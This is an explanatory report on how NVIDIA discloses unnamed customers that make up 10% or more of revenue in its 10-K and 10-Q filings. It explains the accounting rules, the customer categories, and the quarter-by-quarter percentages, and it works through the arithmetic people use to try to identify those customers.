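# NVIDIA's customer-concentration disclosures in its SEC filings

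## What NVIDIA must disclose and how it classes its customers

NVIDIA is an American company that designs graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that many AI developers use to train and run their models. Because its shares trade in the United States, it files an annual report (the 10-K) and three quarterly reports (10-Qs) each year with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the stock market. In a short note in each report, NVIDIA states the share of revenue that came from each customer accounting for at least 10% of it, without naming the customer.

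In the quarter to July 2025, NVIDIA had two such customers, which accounted for 23% and 16% of revenue. NVIDIA (2026) repeated these figures for comparison in its 10-Q a year later. Revenue that quarter was $46.7 billion, so the two customers spent roughly $10.8 billion and $7.5 billion.

Investors want the customers' names because a company with so few large buyers suffers if one of them cuts back. Dave Novosel, an analyst at the research firm Gimme Credit, told Fortune (2025) that the concentration was a significant risk, though he took comfort from the customers' large cash reserves and plans for data centers. His description fits the largest cloud companies, but Fortune pointed out that the buyers may not be the final users of the chips, and a manufacturer that assembles servers on thin margins would offer less reassurance. According to TechSpot, many forecasters predict NVIDIA's growth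 from the capital spending that cloud companies report. They would like to know which orders that spending pays for. The names would also help anyone trying to work out who holds the world's AI computing power.

### The 10% rule

NVIDIA publishes these percentages because of a US accounting rule, ASC 280-10-50-42. ASC is the Accounting Standards Codification, the Financial Accounting Standards Board's rulebook, and Topic 280 covers segments, the divisions through which management runs a company. The rule requires a public company to disclose when a single outside customer accounts for 10% or more of its total revenue. The company must give the amount of revenue from each such customer and identify the segments that made the sales, but it doesn't have to identify the customer.

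Companies under common control count as one customer, and so does each government, according to the exam-preparation site Fatskills. If a manufacturer orders through five subsidiaries, NVIDIA must therefore add their purchases together when it applies the threshold, provided it knows they are under common control. The duty to disclose applies to the company as a whole, whatever its internal structure, according to Deloitte's *On the Radar*, a guide for accountants.

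NVIDIA reports the amount as a whole-number percentage of revenue, so "23%" can mean anything from 22.5% to 23.5%, or $10.5 billion to $11.0 billion for the July 2025 quarter. The company has two segments: Compute & Networking, which includes data-center equipment, and Graphics, which includes gaming cards. It attributes purchases by its 10% customers primarily to Compute & Networking.

The disclosure threshold, 10 percent of revenue, has risen in dollars along with NVIDIA's sales. It was $4.7 billion in the quarter to July 2025 and $11.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026, on reported revenue of $115.8 billion. A customer that spent $10.8 billion in each quarter would have been the largest disclosed customer in the first but would not have appeared in the second.

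NVIDIA also applies the test separately to each period. Three direct customers passed the threshold over the six months to July 2026, but only one did in the second of those two quarters. At least two companies therefore dropped out of the quarterly figures, though they may still have been buying billions of dollars' worth of equipment.

### The rules on naming

A separate set of SEC rules, Regulation S-K, governs how companies describe their business in the annual report. Until 2020, Item 101 of that regulation required a company to name any customer that accounted for at least 10% of consolidated revenue and whose loss would have a material adverse effect on the company. The second condition left room for judgment, and companies could also request an exemption. Akamah's *Strategic Non disclosure of Major Customer Identity* reports that numerous firms obtained exemptions by arguing that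 the names would help their competitors, and tries to distinguish firms with a real competitive concern from those whose managers had other motives for withholding the names.

The SEC dropped the naming requirement in an amendment that took effect in November 2020. Item 101 now requires companies to describe any dependence on certain customers where this is material to an understanding of the business, but it sets no percentage threshold. The amended rule applies to all of NVIDIA's reports from fiscal 2023 onward, so the company can comply with both Item 101 and the accounting standard without naming its largest customers.

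ASC 275, another part of the accounting rulebook, requires NVIDIA to warn investors about the risks of depending on a few customers. Deloitte's *Combination With Other Disclosure Requirements* explains that companies may combine this disclosure with the 10% figures. NVIDIA warns in its customer note that its revenue is concentrated among a limited number of direct and indirect customers, and that the trend may continue.

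SEC staff often ask companies whether their disclosures on major customers are adequate, according to EY (2026). In November 2026, American newspapers reported that the SEC was investigating NVIDIA's accounting practices. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*, the inquiry was at an early stage and The Wall Street Journal could not establish its precise focus. There is therefore no basis yet for linking it to the customer figures.

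### From NVIDIA to the user of the chips

NVIDIA's percentages refer to its direct buyers. Several companies may stand between a direct buyer and the person who runs a model on the chips, such as those in a Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that holds 72 of NVIDIA's newest GPUs.

NVIDIA sells chips and networking parts to server makers, which build them into servers and racks. A server maker may build under its own brand (an original equipment manufacturer, or OEM) or to another firm's order (an original design manufacturer, or ODM). NVIDIA records its revenue from the sale to the server maker, which is a direct customer. Everything the server maker buys counts toward the 10% disclosure threshold, no matter whose racks it is building.

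The server maker then sells the finished rack to a cloud company, which NVIDIA calls an indirect customer because it buys NVIDIA's products through a direct customer. The price the cloud company pays is revenue for the server maker and covers assembly and other suppliers' parts as well as the chips.

Finally, the cloud company rents the rack to an AI lab. The lab uses the rack but pays for computing time and buys no product, so under NVIDIA's definitions it is neither a direct nor an indirect customer for that rack. NVIDIA has occasionally mentioned such a user anyway. In its report for the July 2025 quarter, it wrote that an unnamed "AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of revenue through both direct and indirect customers, as Manufacturing Dive noted. A year later, in a note on lease guarantees, NVIDIA called an affiliate of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT,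 "a customer", without saying whether the affiliate buys directly or how much it buys.

A cloud company can also buy the chips directly from NVIDIA and have its own staff, or a system integrator (a firm that builds and installs computing systems), assemble the racks. That makes the cloud company the direct customer. The same lab may end up renting the same rack in the same building, but the purchase counts toward a different company's 10% threshold.

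The shares NVIDIA discloses can differ considerably from its end customers' shares of revenue. Suppose NVIDIA has revenue of $100 billion in a quarter, and one cloud company's racks account for $18 billion of it, bought in equal parts through three server makers. Including their other orders, the server makers buy $8 billion, $9 billion and $14 billion of equipment from NVIDIA. If no one else reaches the threshold, NVIDIA will report a single direct customer at 14% and will not list the cloud company behind 18% of revenue. A reader who assumed the 14% customer was a cloud company would misidentify it and underestimate the cloud company's share.

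NVIDIA is more open about cloud companies when it announces products. The new racks are shipping at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft's Azure, Oracle's OCI and Nebius, according to the summary of its November 2026 results in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). This list shows where some of the racks went, but not how many each company took or which companies bought directly from NVIDIA.

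### How the definitions changed

NVIDIA has changed which kinds of company it lists as direct and indirect customers. TrendForce reported that the direct list for the July 2025 quarter consisted of board makers, distributors, server makers and system integrators. Cloud providers were on the indirect list, which RCR Wireless gives in full in *Nvidia says two customers represented 39% of revenue in Q2*. Seven months after that quarter ended, NVIDIA put cloud providers and AI model makers on both lists in its 10-K for fiscal 2026.

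| Report | Direct customers | Indirect customers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10-Q, quarter to July 2025 | Add-in board makers, distributors, ODMs, OEMs, system integrators | Cloud providers, consumer internet companies, enterprises, public sector |
| 10-K, fiscal 2026 | The same, plus cloud providers and AI model makers | Cloud providers, neocloud builders, AI model makers, enterprises, public sector |
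| 10-Q, quarter to July 2026 | As in the fiscal 2026 10-K | As in the fiscal 2026 10-K, with "AI clouds" in place of "neocloud builders" |

NVIDIA's wording does not support the conclusion that cloud companies began to buy directly in the second half of 2025. In the RCR Wireless passage, NVIDIA also explained that certain customers "may purchase products directly" and complete the build themselves or through system integrators, but it did not specify what sort of companies these were or include them in its list of direct customers. The corresponding sentence in the 10-K begins "Certain direct customers", so NVIDIA may simply have reclassified existing buyers as direct customers. Either way, under the definition in the later reports, a 10% direct customer could be a server maker, a cloud company or an AI lab. The July 2025 list is also weaker evidence than it appears against a direct buyer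 being a cloud company.

NVIDIA can only estimate how much its indirect customers buy. It has invoices for a server maker's purchases, but it is not a party to the server maker's sale to a cloud company. The server maker may also hold parts in stock past the end of a quarter or use them for a different order than it first planned. In fiscal 2025, NVIDIA gave percentages for large indirect customers and described them as estimates based on purchase orders, product specifications and its own sales data. In the customer notes of the fiscal 2026 10-K and the July 2026 10-Q, it gave percentages for direct customers only. The accounting rule requires nothing more, since it concerns transactions with the company's own customers.

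### Receivables, countries and market platforms

Three other sets of figures in the reports also relate to customer concentration. The first is the concentration of accounts receivable, the money that customers owe NVIDIA on the last day of the period. In October 2025, four direct customers made up a significant part of receivables, according to a summary by Game Industry Library (2025). Because revenue accumulates over a whole quarter or year, a customer that took a large delivery in the final weeks, or that pays slowly, will have a bigger share of receivables than of revenue. At the end of July 2026, customers owed NVIDIA $63.1 billion, about two months' sales at that quarter's pace.

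NVIDIA also divides its revenue by country. In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, it switched from classifying sales by the customer's billing location to classifying them by the country where the direct customer has its head office. Figures for the July 2025 quarter are available on both bases and cover the same sales. On the billing basis, customers outside the United States accounted for 50% of revenue and Singapore alone for 22%, as RCR Wireless reported. On the headquarters basis, the share outside the United States is 30%, and Singapore is not listed separately. All countries other than the United States, Taiwan and China together account for 2%.

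Classifying revenue by customer headquarters does not show where the chips end up either. Sales to a server maker headquartered in Taiwan count as Taiwanese revenue even if every rack it builds goes to Texas, and direct sales to an American cloud company count as U.S. revenue even if the chips go to its data center in Asia. NVIDIA partly corrects for this in a footnote to its fiscal 2026 10-K, where it estimates that 76% of the Data Center revenue from Taiwanese direct customers was attributable to end customers based in the United States and Europe.

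The third set dates from the first quarter of fiscal 2027, when NVIDIA regrouped its revenue by type of market. It combined gaming and its other smaller markets into one category, as Our World in Data's *NVIDIA’s quarterly revenue by market segment* records, and split Data Center revenue into Hyperscale and ACIE (AI Clouds, Industrial, and Enterprise). Hyperscale covers the hyperscalers, the few companies with the largest data centers, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. ACIE covers newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, such as CoreWeave, along with industrial firms and other businesses. In the quarter to October 2026, Hyperscale brought in $60.1 billion and ACIE $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer.

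A server maker that builds for both kinds of buyer doesn't fit clearly into either category. NVIDIA presumably sorts those sales by the company that will receive the racks, so the split would depend partly on the same sort of attribution as its estimates for indirect customers. In the quarter to July 2026, NVIDIA moved one company, again unnamed, from ACIE to Hyperscale because its business model had changed, and recast the earlier figures to match. Comparisons between quarters should use the recast figures, because those first published for the April 2026 quarter counted that company's purchases under ACIE.

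## The disclosed percentages, fiscal 2023 to fiscal 2027

NVIDIA's largest direct customer accounted for 13% of revenue in fiscal 2024 and 22% in fiscal 2026. Total revenue more than tripled over those two years, so revenue from the largest direct customer grew about sixfold, from $7.9 billion to $47.5 billion. The largest customer may not have been the same company in both years.

The annual shares in the table below come from NVIDIA's 10-K for fiscal 2026. That report compares three years, so the table begins with fiscal 2024. NVIDIA reported on fiscal 2023 in the 10-K it filed on February 24, 2023. The shares for the two April quarters come from its 10-Q for April 2026, and those for the July quarters and the half-years come from the 10-Q it filed on August 26, 2026.

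| Period | Revenue | Direct customers at 10% or more | Indirect customers | Filing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fiscal 2024 | $60.9 billion | 13% | No percentage repeated | 10-K, fiscal 2026 |
| Fiscal 2025 | $130.5 billion | 12%, 11%, 11% | No percentage repeated | 10-K, fiscal 2026 |
| Quarter to April 2025 | $44.1 billion | 16%, 14% | No percentage repeated | 10-Q, April 2026 |
| Quarter to July 2025 | $46.7 billion | 23%, 16% | No percentage repeated | 10-Q, July 2026 |
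| Six months to July 2025 | $90.8 billion | 20%, 15% | No percentage repeated | 10-Q, July 2026 |
| Quarter to October 2025 | $57.0 billion | Usually quoted as 22%, 15%, 13%, 11% | No percentage repeated | Not repeated in a later filing |
| Fiscal 2026 | $215.9 billion | 22%, 14% | No percentage in the customer note | 10-K, fiscal 2026 |
| Quarter to April 2026 | $81.6 billion | 21%, 17%, 16% | Some at 10% or more, no percentages | 10-Q, April 2026 |
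| Quarter to July 2026 | $96.2 billion | 16% | Some at 10% or more, no percentages | 10-Q, July 2026 |
| Six months to July 2026 | $177.8 billion | 16%, 15%, 13% | Some at 10% or more, no percentages | 10-Q, July 2026 |
| Quarter to October 2026 | $115.8 billion | No 10-Q yet | No 10-Q yet | Overdue on December 5, 2026 |

The shares for the quarter to October 2025 are less secure than the others. They add up to 61%, and they are compatible with the annual figures: two of the four customers would simply have bought too little in the other three quarters to reach 10% of the year. But the 10-K covers only full years, so it neither confirms nor corrects them. NVIDIA prints year-earlier shares beside the current ones in each 10-Q, so its next quarterly report should settle the matter. (The revenue figure in that row is what remains of fiscal 2026 after subtracting the other three quarters.)

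The number of 10% customers is a poor measure of concentration. NVIDIA had three in fiscal 2025, which together accounted for 34% of revenue, and two in fiscal 2026, which together accounted for 36%.

### The overdue report for October 2026

NVIDIA usually files its 10-Q on the day it announces its results. When it announced its October 2026 results on November 17, it instead promised the 10-Q "in the coming weeks" and posted a supplemental document with extra financial information, according to footnoted*'s *Nvidia breaks its cycle…* (2026). The filing deadline passed on December 4. Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026) reports that this was the first quarterly deadline NVIDIA had missed since 2006 and that it expects to file within the extension period.

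The reason for the delay also bears on the older figures. NVIDIA told the SEC that it had found a material weakness in its internal controls, a flaw that could let a significant error in the accounts go unnoticed. In August, management had still judged the company's disclosure controls effective. The cover of NVIDIA's *Form 10-K* (2026) records that the auditor had attested to its controls over financial reporting. But Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* that NVIDIA now says PwC's audit of those controls no longer holds.

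The weakness NVIDIA described concerns senior managers who failed to report relationships as company policy requires. This has no obvious connection with how the company adds up sales by customer, so it does not mean that the customer shares are wrong. NVIDIA is also re-examining certain shipments of export-controlled products in Taiwan, including any consequences for its accounts, according to ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026). If the company had to restate those sales, its revenue and customer shares for those periods could change.

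### Three customers in April, one in July

In the quarter to April 2026, NVIDIA listed three direct customers that together made up 54% of revenue. In the next quarter it listed only one, at 16%. The half-year figures show a much smaller change in NVIDIA's dependence on its largest buyers than the two quarterly figures do.

Over the six months, three customers accounted for 44% of NVIDIA's $177.8 billion in revenue, or $78.2 billion. If they were the same three as in the April quarter, they accounted for 54% of that quarter's $81.6 billion, or $44.1 billion. Their share of second-quarter revenue would then be about $34 billion, or 36%.

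The calculation depends on the three customers being the same, and the percentages prove that they were, provided NVIDIA grouped related companies in the same way throughout. A company can't reach 10% of a half-year without reaching 10% in at least one of its two quarters, so only the three April customers and the single July customer could have reached 10% for the half-year. The remaining question is whether the July customer was one of the three.

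The customer that spent $15.4 billion in the July quarter can't be the one that accounted for 21% of revenue in the April quarter. The April customer spent $17.1 billion, and the two amounts together are 18% of half-year revenue, while the largest half-year share is 16%. The 21% customer must therefore have fallen below 10% in the July quarter.

If the July customer had been below 10% in April, its half-year share could have been at most 14%. The three April customers would all have been below 10% in July, so none of them could have exceeded 15% for the half-year. No customer could then have reached the 16% reported for the half-year. The July customer must therefore have been one of the two companies at 17% and 16% in April, and the half-year list consists of the same three companies as the April list.

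The half-year shares also limit what each company can have spent. The ranges in the next table allow for NVIDIA's rounding to whole percentages.

| Customer | Spending, quarter to April 2026 | Spending, quarter to July 2026 | Half-year share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company at 21% in April | $16.7–17.5 billion | $8.2–9.6 billion | 15% |
| One of the companies at 17% and 16% | $12.7–14.3 billion | $14.9–15.9 billion | 16% |
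| The other of those two | $12.7–14.3 billion | $7.9–9.6 billion | 13% |

Together the three spent between $31 billion and $35 billion in the July quarter, or 32% to 36% of NVIDIA's revenue. The simple estimate of $34 billion is near the top of that range. Two of them were just below the disclosure threshold of $9.6 billion.

Customer concentration fell from 54% to roughly a third. The company that had been at 21% cut its purchases by about half from one quarter to the next, while sales to customers other than the three grew from about $37.5 billion to more than $60 billion.

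Much of that growth came from direct customers headquartered in Taiwan, which bought $12.0 billion in the April quarter and $27.0 billion in the July quarter. Each of the three large customers had spent more in the April quarter than all the Taiwanese companies together, so all three must have their head offices in the United States. At least three Taiwanese companies shared the $27.0 billion in the July quarter, since none of them reached 10%. American buyers may have placed some orders through Taiwanese server makers instead of buying directly, but new demand from other companies would produce the same figures.

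The nine-month shares in the overdue 10-Q will need similar care. Revenue for the nine months was about $294 billion, so the 10% threshold is about $29.4 billion. The company that accounted for 15% of first-half revenue had already spent about $27 billion by July and would need to spend only a few billion more to appear. All three companies could well be on the nine-month list even if none reached 10% in the October quarter.

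### Customers A and B

In earlier filings, NVIDIA identified its large customers by letter. For the quarter to July 2025, the customers at 23% and 16% were Customer A and Customer B. NVIDIA does not have to keep the same letter for the same company, so readers have to check whether "Customer A" is the same company from one report to the next.

The totals for the first half of fiscal 2026 help check whether the two largest customers were the same in both quarters. The top two accounted for 16% and 14% of revenue in the April quarter, 23% and 16% in the July quarter, and 20% and 15% over the six months. If the largest customer was the same company in both quarters, it spent $7.0 billion and then $10.8 billion, or 19.6% of half-year revenue, which rounds to the 20% NVIDIA reported. On the same assumption, the second-largest customer accounted for 15.0%, which also matches.

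If the two companies had changed places, the one that rose from 14% to 23% would have had between 18% and 19% of half-year revenue, too low to match the 20% figure even allowing for rounding. A company new to the list in July, at 23%, would have had no more than 17%. The same two companies therefore led the list in both quarters, in the same order.

The check doesn't cover the rest of that year. If the same company accounted for 20% of first-half revenue and 22% of full-year revenue, it accounted for about 23% of second-half revenue. That is plausible, but the annual total alone isn't enough to rule out a different company.

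A year later, lettering customers by size would have misled readers. The calculation above shows that the largest customer in the quarter to April 2026 was not the largest in the quarter to July, so "Customer A" would have referred to different companies in consecutive reports.

NVIDIA had stopped using letters by the time it filed its fiscal 2026 10-K on February 25, 2026. The customer note in that filing refers to "one direct customer" and "another direct customer", and it also lists the fiscal 2025 shares without letters. The 10-Qs for April and July 2026 also omit letters. Readers can no longer mistake a letter for an identity, but they also can't tell from a single filing whether a customer appears in more than one period. They can only infer this through arithmetic of the kind used here, which works only when the shares are far enough apart.

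### Indirect customers without percentages

By February 2026, NVIDIA had also dropped the percentages for indirect customers from the customer note. Its new 10-K repeated the fiscal 2025 percentages for direct customers but left out that year's estimates for indirect customers.

NVIDIA still estimates how much revenue comes from indirect customers, in much the same way as before. In the management discussion of its July 2026 10-Q, it reports that a few indirect customers bring in a significant part of its revenue, and that "some" of them account for at least 10% each. The same sentence appears in the April report. Taken literally, "some" means at least two companies, while only one direct customer reached 10% in the quarter. Investors can't tell from this wording whether these indirect customers each account for 10% of revenue or 25%.

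NVIDIA also gives no figure for the unnamed AI research and deployment company that it first mentioned in 2025. In the 2026 reports, it estimates only that this company contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by buying cloud services from NVIDIA's customers.

If NVIDIA publishes indirect shares again, adding them to the direct shares would double-count some revenue. A rack that a server maker builds for a cloud company counts in both the server maker's direct share and the cloud company's indirect share.

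### Four customers too many

Some press reports said NVIDIA had six large customers in the quarter to July 2025, the two at 23% and 16% of revenue and four more at 14%, 11%, 11% and 10%. Together, the six would have accounted for 85%.

NVIDIA lists only two customers for that quarter. The accounting rule requires it to disclose every customer at 10% or more, and its July 2026 10-Q again gives only 23% and 16% for the quarter. The four extra shares therefore can't belong to it.

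They most likely belong to the quarter to July 2024, which NVIDIA would have shown for comparison in the same report. Their sizes fit the figures for fiscal 2025, which includes that quarter. NVIDIA reported customers at 12%, 11% and 11% for that year, and a fourth company at 10% in one quarter could easily have fallen below the threshold over the full year. The error makes NVIDIA look dependent on six companies for nearly all its sales, when the disclosed customers accounted for 39%.

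### Who owes NVIDIA money

In 2026, fewer customers reached 10% of revenue, but more reached 10% of receivables. Three direct customers owed 25%, 18% and 13% of total receivables at the end of January, and three owed 30%, 18% and 16% at the end of April. By the end of July, five owed 22%, 14%, 13%, 11% and 10%, a combined 70%.

Only three companies each accounted for 10% or more of revenue in the six months to July, so at least two of the five large debtors did not. The receivables are therefore evidence of large buyers that the revenue percentages omit, although they don't show how much those companies bought.

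Payment terms explain part of the difference. Customers generally must pay shortly after delivery, but NVIDIA gives some investment-grade companies building large data centers between 90 days and a year. It attributes the growth in receivables during the half-year to these longer terms. The largest debtor owed about $13.9 billion at the end of July. If this was the customer with 16% of the quarter's revenue, it owed about nine-tenths of what it had bought that quarter. Any other customer would have bought less than $9.6 billion in the quarter, so it must still have owed money for earlier deliveries.

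Other customers pay in advance. NVIDIA received $15.6 billion of customer advances in the first half of fiscal 2027. A company that pays this way can be among the largest buyers and still owe almost nothing at the end of the quarter.

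## Attempts to identify the unnamed customers

NVIDIA will not name its largest customers. When it disclosed Customer A's and Customer B's shares of its revenue in August 2025, a representative declined to identify them, according to Newsio's *Nvidia’s top two mystery customers made up 39%*. A spokesperson declined to comment to Fortune, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Two mystery customers alone were responsible for nearly 40%*. Hetzner (2024), in *Nearly half of Nvidia’s revenue comes from just four mystery whales*, attributed the anonymity to competitive reasons. Outsiders have tried to identify the customers using other companies' spending, NVIDIA's sales by country and, since August 2026, a revision to one of NVIDIA's revenue tables.

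### Matching customers to known buyers

Most of the names in the press come from lists of companies known to buy a lot of NVIDIA equipment. Newsio gave the Taiwanese manufacturers Foxconn and Quanta and the American server maker Dell as examples of direct customers, without claiming that any of them was Customer A or B. TechSpot reported speculation about Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle. The two lists are compatible, since a rack that Foxconn builds for Microsoft involves both companies.

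According to Newsio, NVIDIA reported in its filing for that quarter that two indirect customers each accounted for more than 10% of revenue and bought mainly through Customers A and B. Together, these indirect customers must have accounted for more than $9.3 billion in revenue, and more than half of that went through A and B, so at least one of A and B was buying for someone else.

Another approach is to ask which companies could afford the purchases. The Motley Fool's *46% of Nvidia's revenue came from 4 mystery customers last quarter* (2024) listed companies' spending on AI infrastructure, including Oracle's and Tesla's. (The 46% is the sum of 14%, 11%, 11% and 10%. Some reports later attributed these shares to July 2025, but the match with a 2024 article all but confirms that they belong to July 2024.) A customer had to spend $3.0 billion with NVIDIA in the July 2024 quarter to reach the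 disclosure threshold. Oracle had spent $6.9 billion on AI in its previous financial year and planned to double that. Even at the doubled rate, it would have had to spend 87% of its AI budget on NVIDIA products to qualify. Tesla expected to spend somewhat more than $11 billion over the year, or about $2.8 billion a quarter if spread evenly, which would have fallen short even if all of it had gone to NVIDIA.

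Budgets can show that a small buyer is unlikely to be one of the unnamed customers, but they help little in choosing among the largest companies. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google could each afford to buy enough to account for 10% of NVIDIA's revenue, and their budgets also cover buildings, power and other companies' chips.

The most detailed recent attempt is The Information's *Nvidia's Growing Dependence On a Few Big Customers* (September 2026), which covers the three direct customers that made up 44% of revenue in the first half of fiscal 2027. According to 龙's summary of the article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *三家客户贡献44%营收，英伟达越来越依赖大客户了*, the three might include Dell or Hon Hai (Foxconn). The summary also lists Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX as major buyers, and describes Google and Amazon as unlikely to be among the largest because they use many AI chips of their own.

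Daloopa's *NVIDIA Customer Concentration*, by contrast, attributes the concentration to the four biggest hyperscalers, including Google and Amazon, and describes their chip programs as the main risk to NVIDIA. A company that makes its own chips needs fewer of NVIDIA's, but with a large enough budget it can still be one of NVIDIA's biggest customers. According to 龙, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX are developing chips too. Without purchase figures for each company, the argument from in-house chips is only suggestive.

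Dell reported that its revenue from AI servers doubled to $16.4 billion in its second quarter, which ended within a week of NVIDIA's July 2026 quarter. NVIDIA's only customer above 10% of revenue that quarter spent between $14.9 billion and $15.9 billion. If that customer was Dell, it paid NVIDIA more than 90% of what it charged for AI servers, leaving very little for memory, other parts and assembly. Either of the two customers just below the threshold, which spent about $8 billion to $9.6 billion each, would fit Dell's figures better.

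The year-earlier figures fit Dell less well. If Dell's AI-server revenue doubled, it was about $8.2 billion in the year-earlier period, when Customer A spent $10.8 billion with NVIDIA and Customer B spent $7.5 billion. Dell could have been either customer only if it was buying well ahead of its own sales. Server makers do build up stock, so the figures make Dell less likely but don't rule it out.

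### Elimination by headquarters

NVIDIA's sales by country are a stricter test, because a customer can't have bought more than all the companies in its home country combined. The table assigns revenue to the country where the customer is headquartered. Its annual figures come from the *Segment Information* note in NVIDIA's fiscal 2026 10-K, and its quarterly figures come from the company's 10-Qs.

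| Period | Spending by each 10% customer | All Taiwanese customers | Possible headquarters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fiscal 2024 | $7.9 billion | $14.9 billion | United States, Taiwan or China |
| Fiscal 2025 | $15.7 billion, $14.4 billion, $14.4 billion | $23.6 billion | At most one in Taiwan and one in China |
| Fiscal 2026, largest | $47.5 billion | $42.3 billion | United States |
| Fiscal 2026, second | $30.2 billion | $42.3 billion | United States or Taiwan |
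| Quarter to July 2025, Customer A | $10.8 billion | $8.9 billion | United States |
| Quarter to July 2025, Customer B | $7.5 billion | $8.9 billion | United States or Taiwan |
| Quarter to April 2026 | $17.1 billion, $13.9 billion, $13.1 billion | $12.0 billion | United States for all three |

The largest customer in fiscal 2026 accounted for 22% of revenue, or at least $46.4 billion after allowing for rounding. Customers in Taiwan spent $42.3 billion in total, those in China $19.7 billion, and those in the rest of the world outside the United States $4.3 billion. The largest customer must therefore have been American, which is evidence that it was not Foxconn or Quanta, both of which are Taiwanese.

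The second-largest customer could have been Taiwanese, but this is less likely if it was the same company as Customer B in the July 2025 quarter. If Customer B was Taiwanese, all other Taiwanese buyers together would have accounted for only $1.4 billion that quarter. That seems too little, because Taiwan has several large server makers as well as graphics-card makers such as Asus and MSI.

This test indicates that the three large customers of the April 2026 quarter were all American. The same three made up the half-year list that The Information was trying to explain. Of the two server makers it suggested, the test excludes Hon Hai but not Dell. The July quarter's figures alone wouldn't have excluded Hon Hai, because Taiwanese purchases had risen to $27.0 billion by then.

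The test also rules out companies from smaller countries. Digital Journal's *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026) reports scrutiny of NVIDIA's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that US authorities have investigated over suspected chip shipments to China. Singapore falls under "Other", which stayed below 10% of revenue in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, so no company that NVIDIA classes as Singaporean was a 10% customer in any of those years.

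This reasoning depends on how NVIDIA treats subsidiaries. NVIDIA says it assigns revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters, but the note does not specify whether that means a subsidiary's own head office or its parent's. The 10% rule treats companies under common control as one customer. If NVIDIA classes subsidiaries by their own head offices, Foxconn could be a single 10% customer while some of its purchases count as American revenue. To have been the largest customer in fiscal 2026, Foxconn would have needed at least $4 billion of purchases booked outside Taiwan, and in practice much more, since other Taiwanese companies were also buying. That is possible for a group with factories in several countries.

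Customer A is a reason to take this possibility seriously. According to the country figures, it was American, and the filing's remark about indirect customers suggests that it bought for others. But its payments to NVIDIA exceeded what Dell, the largest American server maker, earned from AI servers. Customer A may have been an American cloud company buying mostly for itself, with Customer B handling most of the purchases for the two indirect customers. Or Customer A may have been a foreign server maker whose American subsidiary NVIDIA counted as American. In that case, the argument for ruling out Foxconn also fails for the other periods.

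### Two versions of one table

In the quarter to July 2026, NVIDIA moved one unnamed company from ACIE to Hyperscale and revised its earlier figures. Readers can estimate the company's earlier purchases by comparing NVIDIA's May and August tables. Total Data Center revenue is the same in both, so the increase in Hyperscale revenue between them is the amount NVIDIA attributes to that company, provided NVIDIA made no other change at the same time.

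| Quarter to | Hyperscale, May version | Hyperscale, August version | Difference | Share of NVIDIA's revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2024 | $10.69 billion | $10.93 billion | $0.24 billion | 0.9% |
| July 2024 | $10.62 billion | $13.42 billion | $2.80 billion | 9.3% |
| October 2024 | $13.39 billion | $15.64 billion | $2.25 billion | 6.4% |
| January 2025 | $19.09 billion | $19.95 billion | $0.85 billion | 2.2% |
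| April 2025 | $17.60 billion | $22.26 billion | $4.66 billion | 10.6% |
| July 2025 | $23.88 billion | $24.17 billion | $0.29 billion | 0.6% |
| October 2025 | $30.34 billion | $35.14 billion | $4.80 billion | 8.4% |
| January 2026 | $33.81 billion | $42.21 billion | $8.40 billion | 12.3% |
| April 2026 | $37.87 billion | $43.05 billion | $5.18 billion | 6.3% |

The company's purchases total $29.5 billion over the nine quarters but vary widely. It bought $4.7 billion of equipment in one quarter, less than $0.3 billion in the next and $4.8 billion in the one after. This pattern looks more like a buyer fitting out a few large sites than a cloud company adding capacity steadily.

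At least some of the equipment must have come through other companies. In the April 2025 quarter, the purchases amounted to 10.6% of NVIDIA's revenue. If the company had bought everything directly, NVIDIA would have had to list it as a 10% customer, but the only two customers listed accounted for 16% and 14% of revenue.

The comparison stops at April 2026 because NVIDIA published the July figures only after the move. The company was still in Hyperscale in November. NVIDIA reported that ACIE revenue had grown 195% in a year, to $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer. That growth rate matches the August version of the year-earlier figure. The May version would have given about 128%.

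### Is the company SpaceX?

Gene Munster of the investment firm Deepwater Asset Management named SpaceX, which had merged with the AI developer xAI earlier in 2026. Benzinga's *Elon Musk's SPCX Now Accounts for 5% of Nvidia Revenue* (2026) reports his estimate that SpaceX accounted for about 5% of NVIDIA's revenue in the July quarter, or $4.8 billion, up from roughly 3% the previous quarter. Channelchek's *Nvidia’s Quiet Growth Engine Is Now Orbiting the Earth* notes that NVIDIA has not confirmed the estimate.

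The company that NVIDIA moved accounted for 6.3% of revenue in the April quarter, about twice Munster's figure of 3%. Either that company is not SpaceX or Munster underestimated SpaceX's earlier purchases. If it is SpaceX and his 5% figure for July is also correct, its purchases fell slightly, from $5.2 billion to $4.8 billion, although both reports describe them as rising.

Munster argues for SpaceX on the basis of its size. It plans to bring 8 gigawatts of computing capacity online next year, which he compares with Meta and Amazon. But NVIDIA gave a new business model as the reason for the move, and other evidence suggests that SpaceX fits that explanation. xAI had built its data centers to develop its own model, Grok. In May 2026, during the quarter in which NVIDIA made the change, IDC (2026) described an agreement with the AI developer Anthropic as a sign that the merged company could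 sell computing capacity on a large scale. *NVIDIA Wins Exclusive SpaceX Pact For Space-Based AI Servers* (Leong, 2026) reported that SpaceX's quarterly AI revenue then rose by 213% to $2.56 billion, helped by hosting agreements with companies including Google.

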